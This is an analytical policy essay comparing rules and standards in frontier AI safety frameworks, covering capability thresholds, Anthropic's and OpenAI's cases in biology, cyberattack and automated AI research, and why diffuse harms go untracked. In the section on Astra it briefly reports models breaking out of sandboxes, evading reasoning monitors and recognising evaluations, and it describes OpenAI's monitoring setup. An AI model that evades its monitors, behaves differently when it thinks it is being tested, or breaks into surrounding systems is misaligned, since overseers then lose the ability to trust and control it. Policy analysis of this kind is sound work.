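Lawmakers face a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while what a standard requires is decided afterwards, for example by a court. Rules usually cost more to create, and standards usually cost more to interpret and apply. A rule is better value when the same decision comes up often, because lawmakers write it once, while people have to interpret a standard each time.

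On cost alone, rules would suit many diffuse harms, because these recur in millions of similar conversations or job applications, and standards would suit rare catastrophes. Even so, catastrophes need rules, because a court that decided after an epidemic what care a developer should have taken would be too late to prevent it. The prospect of a lawsuit might still make a developer more careful, but no company could pay for damage on that scale.

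In an if-then commitment, the trigger resembles a rule, especially when the developer fixes a test score in advance, and the demand for "sufficient" safeguards is a standard. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) advises regulators of the most advanced AI to begin mostly with broad principles, watch closely how developers comply, and move towards specific rules over time. Rules are easier to check, but they become outdated quickly, catch some harmless cases while missing some dangerous ones, and encourage companies to look for loopholes. US nuclear regulators moved the other way in the 1990s, from detailed requirements towards principles, after those requirements had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island.

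Schuett and colleagues base their advice largely on how poorly people understand the risks and how new the safety practices are, and little on how suddenly a harm strikes. An employment regulator with decades of experience dealing with discrimination might be better able to write a precise rule than a regulator facing a new biological threat.

### Diffuse harms that tip and catastrophic risks that climb

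The two harm curves are extremes, and some real harms may not follow the one expected of them. For example, a diffuse harm could have a tipping point. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models an economy in which people who work out problems for themselves also add a little to shared knowledge. AI agents that give good personal advice save people this effort, so they contribute less. In the model, if people reduce their effort quickly enough and the advice passes a certain accuracy, the shared knowledge eventually disappears, even though the advice remains good.

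A summary from MIT describes the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents while shared knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. This would be a capability limit for a diffuse harm. But the collapse depends on the assumptions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) explains that the economy has separate knowledge-rich and knowledge-poor states only when effort responds strongly to AI accuracy and personal and shared knowledge depend heavily on each other. Otherwise, better AI can reduce the stock of knowledge gradually.

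*The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports an even clearer sudden drop in a simulation of people who come to depend on AI. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, people's own capability stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80, but falls to 0.16 when AI capability reaches 0.90. A threshold for this harm would need a wide safety margin, as a threshold for a weapon would.

Other simulations place the tipping point elsewhere. In *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), it depends on how much people rely on AI. In *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026), collapse follows when AI-written material dominates the web or people rely too heavily on AI answers. Testing one model's capability would not reveal either point. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a broader danger, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers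 a catastrophe. The critical point would lie in the accumulated damage from many sources, so no developer could find it by testing its own model. All of this is theory and simulation, which shows that a diffuse harm could reach a tipping point but not that any real one will.

Catastrophic risks may also rise smoothly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates the expected harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attacks attempted each year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm a success causes. Any of these could grow gradually. The paper then adjusts the total for how the developer releases the model, lowering it for restricted access and possibly raising it if anyone can download the weights. The expected harm from cyberattacks therefore depends partly on context too.

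Even so, steady progress can produce a steep rise in an attack's success rate when the attack has many steps that must all succeed. The paper draws on tests in a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps. If a model succeeded at each step 90 percent of the time, it would complete about 3 percent of such attacks. At 95 percent per step it would complete 19 percent, and at 99 percent per step, 72 percent. An attacker who can retry a failed step would succeed with a weaker model, so that rise might begin at a lower level of capability than these figures suggest.

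For AI that speeds up AI research, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a trigger based on the pace of progress instead of expected harm. Developers would measure AI progress, establish its usual trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. This would give them a fixed cut-off even if capability rose gradually, as long as they could measure the rate reliably.

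## How precise catastrophic-risk thresholds have proved in practice

Premise 2 of the argument is that catastrophic risks supply a discrete trigger, a valid test and a matching safeguard. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had built models that came close to three of their thresholds, for biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. The premise fit some of these thresholds much better than others. Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the biological threshold. On cyberattack, OpenAI went from a suspicion to a firm finding in under four weeks. On AI research, well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold, and the company revised the definition twice as its models approached it.

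### Biology's "zone of ambiguity"

In May 2025, Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards, for some of its models. ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using the models to make chemical or biological weapons. It includes tighter security for the model weights, as well as separate systems, called classifiers, that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic had not established that its models could give such people serious help, but it activated ASL-3 as a precaution because it could no longer show that they couldn't.

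When Anthropic published version 3 of its policy in February 2026, it said it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue convincingly that a given model posed little risk. But passing those tests wasn't convincing evidence of high risk either, a situation Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity".

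Testing by proxy predictably produces a zone of ambiguity, because quick tests are much more informative when models fail them than when they pass. Once models pass, the ambiguity lasts until someone runs a harder test that is closer to the real task.

Anthropic looked for such a test and supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people work with real cells and reagents. The results were ambiguous too, and these studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

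### What novices achieved in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this type. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to use, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

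Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three central tasks, the study's main measure (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people with them succeeded against 55.3 percent without, although chance could explain that gap. People with models also got further through almost every stage. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

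Computer-based tests suggest that models help novices much more than the laboratory study did. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, and on a virology test from 5.1 to 27.7 percent. The two studies set different tasks, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the setting alone. Still, a developer with only the computer results would probably conclude that its models gave novices a lot of help, while one with only the laboratory results might conclude that they gave very little.

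The laboratory trial doesn't show that the models of mid-2025 were below the threshold. So few people finished the central tasks that the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to models more than doubling it. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent. Eight weeks is also short compared with the six months that Karnofsky gives his imagined attacker, and people who had got further by the end might have pulled ahead with more time.

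A larger trial would narrow the uncertainty about the effect, but it wouldn't settle whether the effect is large enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic's threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, but Anthropic gives no number for "significantly". If a perfect trial found an increase of exactly 1.4 times, Anthropic's staff could still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. A developer could remove the ambiguity in the wording by choosing a figure, as Karnofsky does when he suggests a 10 percent chance of success.

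The delay between a trial and its results is harder to fix. This trial ended in August 2025, but its results came out in February 2026, when Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Even a precise result for the older models would have been of limited use in that assessment.

### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Anthropic had changed its rules in a way that suited this problem before it arose. Its first policy, in 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. According to the history of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the October 2024 revision replaced those tests with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model is far enough below each threshold. Anthropic thought that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or prove too strict, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Under the new rule, the stronger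 safeguards applied once the easy tests stopped providing a good argument that a model wasn't dangerous, even if Anthropic had no proof that it was.

OpenAI used much the same rule for Astra when it announced that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of cyber capability. To illustrate the rule's effect, suppose the threshold is a true capability of 70 and a test can be off by a certain margin in either direction.

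| Rule | Acts at a measured score of (margin of 10) | Acts at a measured score of (margin of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for proof that the model has crossed | 80 | 90 |
| Go by the best estimate | 70 | 70 |
| Act unless the developer can rule out a crossing | 60 | 50 |

With a margin of error of 10, the line at 70 becomes a band from 60 to 80. A developer that waits for proof of a crossing acts at 80, while one that must rule out a crossing acts at 60. A less accurate test widens the band, so the first developer can carry on for longer and the second has to act sooner. The "cannot rule out" rule therefore gives a developer a reason to improve its tests, because only better evidence will let it go without the safeguards.

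Nobody can rule out anything completely, so the rule needs a stated level of confidence, but neither company gives one. Once models saturate a test, the rule also applies to every later model, and the threshold becomes a permanent requirement that no longer distinguishes between models.

A precaution is also poor evidence for persuading others to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it facts it could use to urge governments and rival companies to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A company can reasonably install classifiers because it isn't sure whether its model is dangerous, but it will have trouble using that uncertainty to convince a sceptical government that the whole industry should take expensive measures.

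### Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face

In August 2026, OpenAI had two reasons to tighten its controls. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded, from a few days of tests and expert assessments, that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Astra had played no part in the break-in. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* cites Axios's suggestion that this may have been the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk. Much of the slowdown had started before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, which weakens the case that the threshold caused it.

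Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference earlier that week that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe. OpenAI's own accounts let readers separate most of the steps by cause.

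| What OpenAI did | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which leading models could execute code or use internet tools, then readmitted them case by case | Break-in |
| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Break-in |
| Extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor | Break-in |
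| Extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools | Astra's capability |
| Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra's capability |
| Held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August | Both |
| Limited Astra's most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers at first | Astra's capability |

The two-week pause, which has attracted the most attention, is weak evidence about the threshold because OpenAI ties it directly to Hugging Face. The restrictions specific to Astra are better evidence. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI might have imposed similar restrictions without a written framework, given what had just happened, but the framework's rules for Critical models gave staff a ready reason to stop work on a model that no customer had yet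 used.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Detectors check each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it, and pass anything worrying to more capable automated investigators. When the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, which applies the "cannot rule out" rule to a single run instead of a whole model.

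By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that its suspicion was correct. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine once the browser opened a file. It built another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

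These results measure something much closer to the dangerous ability than any biological test does. Testers can safely let a model attack real software on an isolated machine, but they cannot safely test whether a novice would succeed in making a weapon. This probably explains most of the difference between OpenAI's quick answer and Anthropic's long uncertainty. The finding still involved some judgement, because one version of the Critical standard requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, and the published expert tests cover one browser and one operating system.

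OpenAI also decided on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. In the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving about one in twelve for the other safeguards to catch. In a simulation with the cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers instruct it to. Models also increasingly recognise tests, which makes good behaviour in them less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases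 that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

For cyberattack, then, the trigger and the test roughly met the requirement in premise 2. OpenAI still judged for itself whether the safeguards matched the danger.

### A threshold for the pace of AI research

The threshold for automated AI research has been the least precise of the three. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below it, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it had already promised, when it launched Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar report, so Anthropic met part of that requirement without first deciding whether a model had crossed it.

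Some of the evidence for Anthropic's argument came from surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026) cites earlier research that found it difficult to get calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

Under Anthropic's current policy, a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also crosses it if AI progress reaches twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency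 each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of ninefold. At double the pace, two such years fit into one, for a gain of 81-fold.

Anthropic has had trouble defining what counts as a doubling. Readers could take version 3 to mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of each researcher, so in April the company specified that it meant progress. In July it clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace and AI tools only keep it where it was. AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened in that case, but the trend might simply continue at a steady rate. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both changes are reasonable, but Anthropic was still working out what the trigger meant when the model arrived, and an if-then commitment is supposed to fix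 the trigger beforehand.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not yet reached a doubling, though SiliconANGLE noted that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, putting the central estimate just below 2 and describing exceeding 2 as plausible. METR, which saw the private version, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean about 76-fold progress in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference too small for any measurement of AI progress to detect.

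METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold, though it agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. After METR published a broader assessment in November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

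That assessment is very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's estimate as roughly double the earlier pace, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. With Anthropic's ninefold baseline, that range implies between about 17-fold and 729-fold progress in a year. METR's comparison period isn't quite the one in Anthropic's policy, but the range shows that the decision to act depends heavily on the burden of proof. A company that waited for proof of a crossing would not act, since 1.3 is well below the threshold of 2, while a company that had to rule out a crossing would act at once. In August, Anthropic seems to have gone by its best estimate, a less cautious rule than the one it had used for biology.

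Anthropic changed its answer on 10 November. In an amended share prospectus, which Zinner quotes, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. These statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Forecasts are useful here because benchmark scores show faster progress only months after the research behind it.

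Outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the public has to take the company's word that it crossed the threshold in November and not in July.

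Anthropic was still working out the implications when it announced the finding. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. The threshold may have contributed to that decision, but the stated reason is too general to show that it did.

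### What Anthropic changed, and whether it was right to

Before 2026, Anthropic adjusted its policy several times but kept its central promise. In October 2024, it turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive independently into a "checkpoint" that prompted further tests, because it no longer believed that this ability, at the level first set, required ASL-3. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, and much less from an employee stealing the weights. This is plausible, but the timing shows how easily a company can revise a safeguard just as it is due to take effect.

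Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the promise to hold back, but version 3 dropped it. Anthropic attributed this to the ambiguity of the thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of the later safeguards. It cited a RAND report's conclusion that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to comply with them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

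Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good. In other situations, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

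A delay therefore depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals as well as on its own models, and the company concedes that it will often lack that information. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when a company would be most tempted to cut corners. In its defence, Anthropic cites the worry about falling behind such rivals and argues that a company that stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research.

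TNW is more sceptical of voluntary restraint, describing the norm as fragile and saying there is no referee. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that both companies had slowed or restricted some of their work but neither was stopping. It also reports Anthropic's view that its existing safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back. An outside requirement would directly address the worry about rivals because it would bind them too.

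Version 3 replaces the old promise with more openness. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of these goals in October, nearly three months early, by completing an automated system for finding jailbreaks, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded. METR's review is stronger evidence for the change, because an outside organisation saw the private report and publicly disagreed with part of it. As of 2 December 2026, the newest version of the policy that Anthropic listed was version 3.4, from July.

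### Failed measurements or successful prompts

These cases can be read as showing that the thresholds failed as measurements. Only the cyber threshold produced a clear answer, though catastrophic risks were supposed to suit if-then commitments because their thresholds could be precise. A more favourable reading is that a threshold is mainly meant to make a company act in time, and that exact measurement is helpful but not essential. Anthropic credits its policy with leading it to develop better classifiers, and it introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost without ever settling whether its models required it.

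The right reading depends largely on what the safeguard costs. In the earlier illustration, a model past the threshold caused 500 units of harm and the safeguard cost 50, so the developer should act once it estimated about a 10 percent chance that the model had crossed. If the safeguard were instead a halt to development that cost 300, the required chance would be about 60 percent. A developer whose tests leave it with an estimate of 30 percent should therefore install the classifiers but keep working. A vague threshold can justify a cheap safeguard without justifying an expensive one.

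This fits what the companies did. Anthropic adopted classifiers on uncertain evidence and dropped its general promise to pause. OpenAI tightened security around Astra on suspicion, but had a firm finding before it decided on release. It also means that premise 2 can be true in a weaker form than its supporters usually intend. For biological weapons, the available tests are good enough to justify a precaution, although they can't show when a model becomes dangerous. A defender of the current division could accept that weaker standard, but would then have to apply it to diffuse harms too.

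## The reasons developers give for leaving diffuse harms out

Developers rarely argue explicitly that diffuse harms are hard to set thresholds for. That is an outsider's summary, and the closest statement to it is Karnofsky's remark that harms which build up over many incidents may be too hard to prepare for. Developers mostly describe the risks they include and say little about leaving out harms such as bias and loneliness. Readers have to infer the reasons from selection criteria, footnotes and a few sentences about persuasion, which OpenAI tracked until 2025.

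Developers might leave out a diffuse harm because no threshold would work for it, or because they think other harms are worse. Only the first reason would support premise 3, the claim that developers can't define a trigger, a test and a safeguard for diffuse harms.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most explicit rules for what to include. OpenAI tracks a capability, and sets thresholds for it, only if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria:

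- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path by which a frontier model would enable severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021. An outcome can count as new because of its scale, its cost or the kind of person who could cause it.
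- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed the list. Meta had published version 1.1 of the framework about ten weeks earlier. That version also focused on potential catastrophic outcomes, according to AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policies.

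OpenAI has published a verdict on only one of the diffuse harms discussed here. It explains that the framework is for risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". This suggests that severity was the problem, but OpenAI doesn't go through the criteria one by one, and it gives no verdict on bias or emotional dependence. On a fair reading, the definitions give roughly these results:

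| Criterion | Biological weapons | Persuasion | Bias in hiring | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes, for economic loss | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly | Partly | Yes, but as behaviour more than ability | Poorly before release |
| Severe | Yes | OpenAI implies not | Only at enormous scale | Possibly, across all users |
| Net new | Yes | In scale and cost | Mostly not | Partly |
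| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Usually not | Usually not | Not as a total |

The severity criterion excludes less than it seems to. With the hiring tool described earlier, 2,000 of every 100,000 applicants lose a callback. If each lost callback were worth $10,000, the damage would reach $200 billion only after a billion applications, so bias in one product falls well short. The chatbot that isolates 300,000 of its 100 million users comes closer. If one in a hundred of those isolated users came to grave harm as a result, the total would be 3,000 people, which would meet OpenAI's definition if the company adds up harm across users.

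The last criterion excludes more. An employer can switch off a biased tool, and a developer can retrain a chatbot that encourages dependence. Neither step restores a lost year of work or a life, so many of the individual harms are irremediable. But a diffuse harm is severe only in total, and the developer can still stop the total from growing. With an engineered pathogen, the developer may have no way to stop the harm. This criterion is the closest OpenAI comes to excluding harms for being gradual, but it concerns how harm develops over time, while the two harm curves concerned how harm changes with capability.

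OpenAI more likely dropped persuasion because it thought the harm was too small or the remedy lay elsewhere than because persuasion is hard to measure. Its treatment of nuclear weapons suggests this. In the same revision, the company stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons development fully without access to classified information. It moved them to "Research Categories", a list of abilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI left persuasion off that list too, which *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, finds unacceptable. If poor measurement had been the main obstacle, persuasion would have belonged on the list.

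### Size, novelty and time to react

Developers most often justify leaving diffuse harms out by the size of the harms. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention proportionate to their magnitude, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly describes its capability levels as a way to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier Meta document in April 2026, covers only catastrophic outcomes in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Meta handles a broader set of risks through its general AI governance.

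This reason is about priorities and would apply even if a perfect threshold for bias existed, so it doesn't support premise 3. Because it also depends on the current size of each harm, a developer that relies on it should reconsider as its products gain users.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out the industry's shared position. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It considers safety frameworks especially valuable for risks where a model adds to the danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines allow, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and its effects could be instantaneous or irreversible. These criteria are close to OpenAI's, except that OpenAI also requires the risk to be measurable. The Forum's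 figure for large-scale economic damage is tens of billions of dollars, which is lower than OpenAI's.

If a threshold requires a model to add to existing danger, bias is the clearest harm to exclude. Employers discriminated long before AI, and they could already do it with software in 2021. The case for excluding persuasion is weaker, because propaganda is old but holding a cheap, tailored conversation with each of a million voters is new. OpenAI's definition covers this by counting a change in scale or cost as new. How much the requirement excludes therefore depends on how narrowly a developer describes the outcome.

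The Forum makes a stronger point about speed. It argues that fast-moving risks usually give too little warning before they take full effect, so developers may have no time to respond. By implication, developers can correct a slower harm by updating the model after release, which would not stop an epidemic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes such a correction for distressed users. The company reports that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and updated ChatGPT's default model, which reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent.

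However, a developer can correct a harm only after noticing it, and diffuse harms tend to be slow to detect. If a chatbot harms 1,000 people a month and its developer takes ten months to find the cause, 10,000 people are harmed before the developer can correct it. A slow harm leaves more time to react, but it can also be harder to detect, and some of that time passes before anyone notices it.

The Forum also argues that countries broadly agree that chemical weapons and attacks on infrastructure are dangerous, and that international law already covers them in some cases, while culture may shape how people see other AI risks. Developers' own frameworks mostly leave this reason out. It is plausible for political persuasion, since countries may disagree about what counts as legitimate campaigning and what counts as interference. It is less convincing for discrimination in hiring, which many countries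 prohibit. Even where views differ, a company could set a separate threshold for each market.

### Doubts about tests, and remedies outside the model

The reason most relevant to premise 3 is the claim that pre-release tests reveal too little about some harms. OpenAI makes this claim in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. It argues that many risks from harmful manipulation, such as the use of models in influence operations, "are best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring", with pre-release tests playing a smaller part.

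This argument makes good sense for influence operations. Someone running a network of fake accounts may ask a model for a thousand short posts about immigration, each of which an ordinary campaigner might also request. The posts become an influence operation because of who sends them and under how many names. A test of the model can't reveal that, but an investigator who sees the accounts together might. The argument is weaker for emotional dependence. Monitoring can show that someone talks to a chatbot for six hours a day, but not whether the chatbot caused the person's isolation, so it has some of the same limits as testing.

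Developers can also combine monitoring with a threshold. For cyberattacks, OpenAI has capability thresholds but also looks for misuse after release, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. A developer could likewise set a capability threshold for manipulation and monitor more intensively once a model reaches it.

OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It publishes three tiers of capability each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. The company had excluded persuasion from its own criteria 13 months before it released the governance framework, so it probably brought manipulation back more because of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI than because it had changed its mind. When the governance framework came out, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how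 it manages the most serious risks.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU code, illustrates what a broader scope could look like. A developer that followed it would always assess manipulation, as well as cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. It would also review risks to public health, fundamental rights and society, and select some for further assessment based on factors such as how quickly they occur, whether anyone can remedy them and how far they could cascade. The template lists bias among the model tendencies to consider, and the number of users among the conditions of use. The developer would weigh speed and remediability with other factors, whereas OpenAI's criteria exclude any harm that is both slow and remediable.

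Meta takes a middle course by keeping a separate set of outcomes that might be catastrophic but need more research before it can measure them rigorously. It investigates these outcomes further, as OpenAI does with nuclear weapons.

OpenAI also says it dropped persuasion because many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It supports laws on labelling the origin of AI-made content and sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry body that works on standards for these labels. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company will handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), also thought the change might mean that OpenAI was starting to treat persuasion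 as a matter for society and regulators.

But a harm can call for both a societal response and safeguards from the developer. Society also has to prepare for pandemics, and OpenAI promises in its framework to help with that preparation if a model reaches the Critical level in biology, while still requiring safeguards on the model. So the need for a societal response to persuasion doesn't by itself explain why persuasion has no threshold. OpenAI would also have to argue that nothing a developer does to the model would help much, and its rules against political manipulation suggest that it doesn't believe that.

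### Cyberattack as a borderline case

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity doesn't fit well with the idea that thresholds are for sudden catastrophes. A model reaches it if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The main harm OpenAI describes is more attacks of existing kinds, which might upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

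A million extra attacks costing $200,000 each would do $200 billion in damage, although none would be a catastrophe alone. The damage would build up over months and depend on how many criminals used the model, which makes it look much like an accumulating harm. Investigators would also struggle to say how much of the damage was due to AI, because criminals were already carrying out such attacks and seldom disclose their tools.

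OpenAI has to read its criteria broadly to include this harm. The attacks are of an old kind, so more of them count as net new only because of their scale and cost. Each attack harms its victims immediately, but the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars only when the attacks are added together. If the company read the criteria as broadly for persuasion, a large campaign of cheap, tailored propaganda could reasonably count as net new, and each conversation would have an immediate effect. It would still be harder to show that the campaign caused thousands of deaths or a comparable financial loss.

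There are better grounds for treating cyberattacks and political persuasion differently. Astra's assessment showed that testers can measure fairly directly a model's ability to carry out attacks. A hospital that loses access to its records has also plainly been harmed, while a voter who changes their mind may just have heard a good argument. Safeguards against cyberattacks therefore have a clearer target, though they also hinder people who look for security flaws in order to fix them.

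OpenAI has another reason for its cyber threshold. If a model got past the company's own controls, OpenAI could lose its ability to track every other risk. After the break-in at Hugging Face, this danger is no longer hypothetical, and it would justify the threshold even if no criminal ever used the model.

Google's framework has thresholds for cyberattack and, on an exploratory basis, manipulation. Google recommends the same security for the model weights in both cases, partly because it thinks society can adapt to each. For manipulation, it adds that the harm would develop more slowly, and concludes from this that very costly security isn't justified. OpenAI goes much further, using a similar observation in its last criterion as a reason to have no threshold at all.

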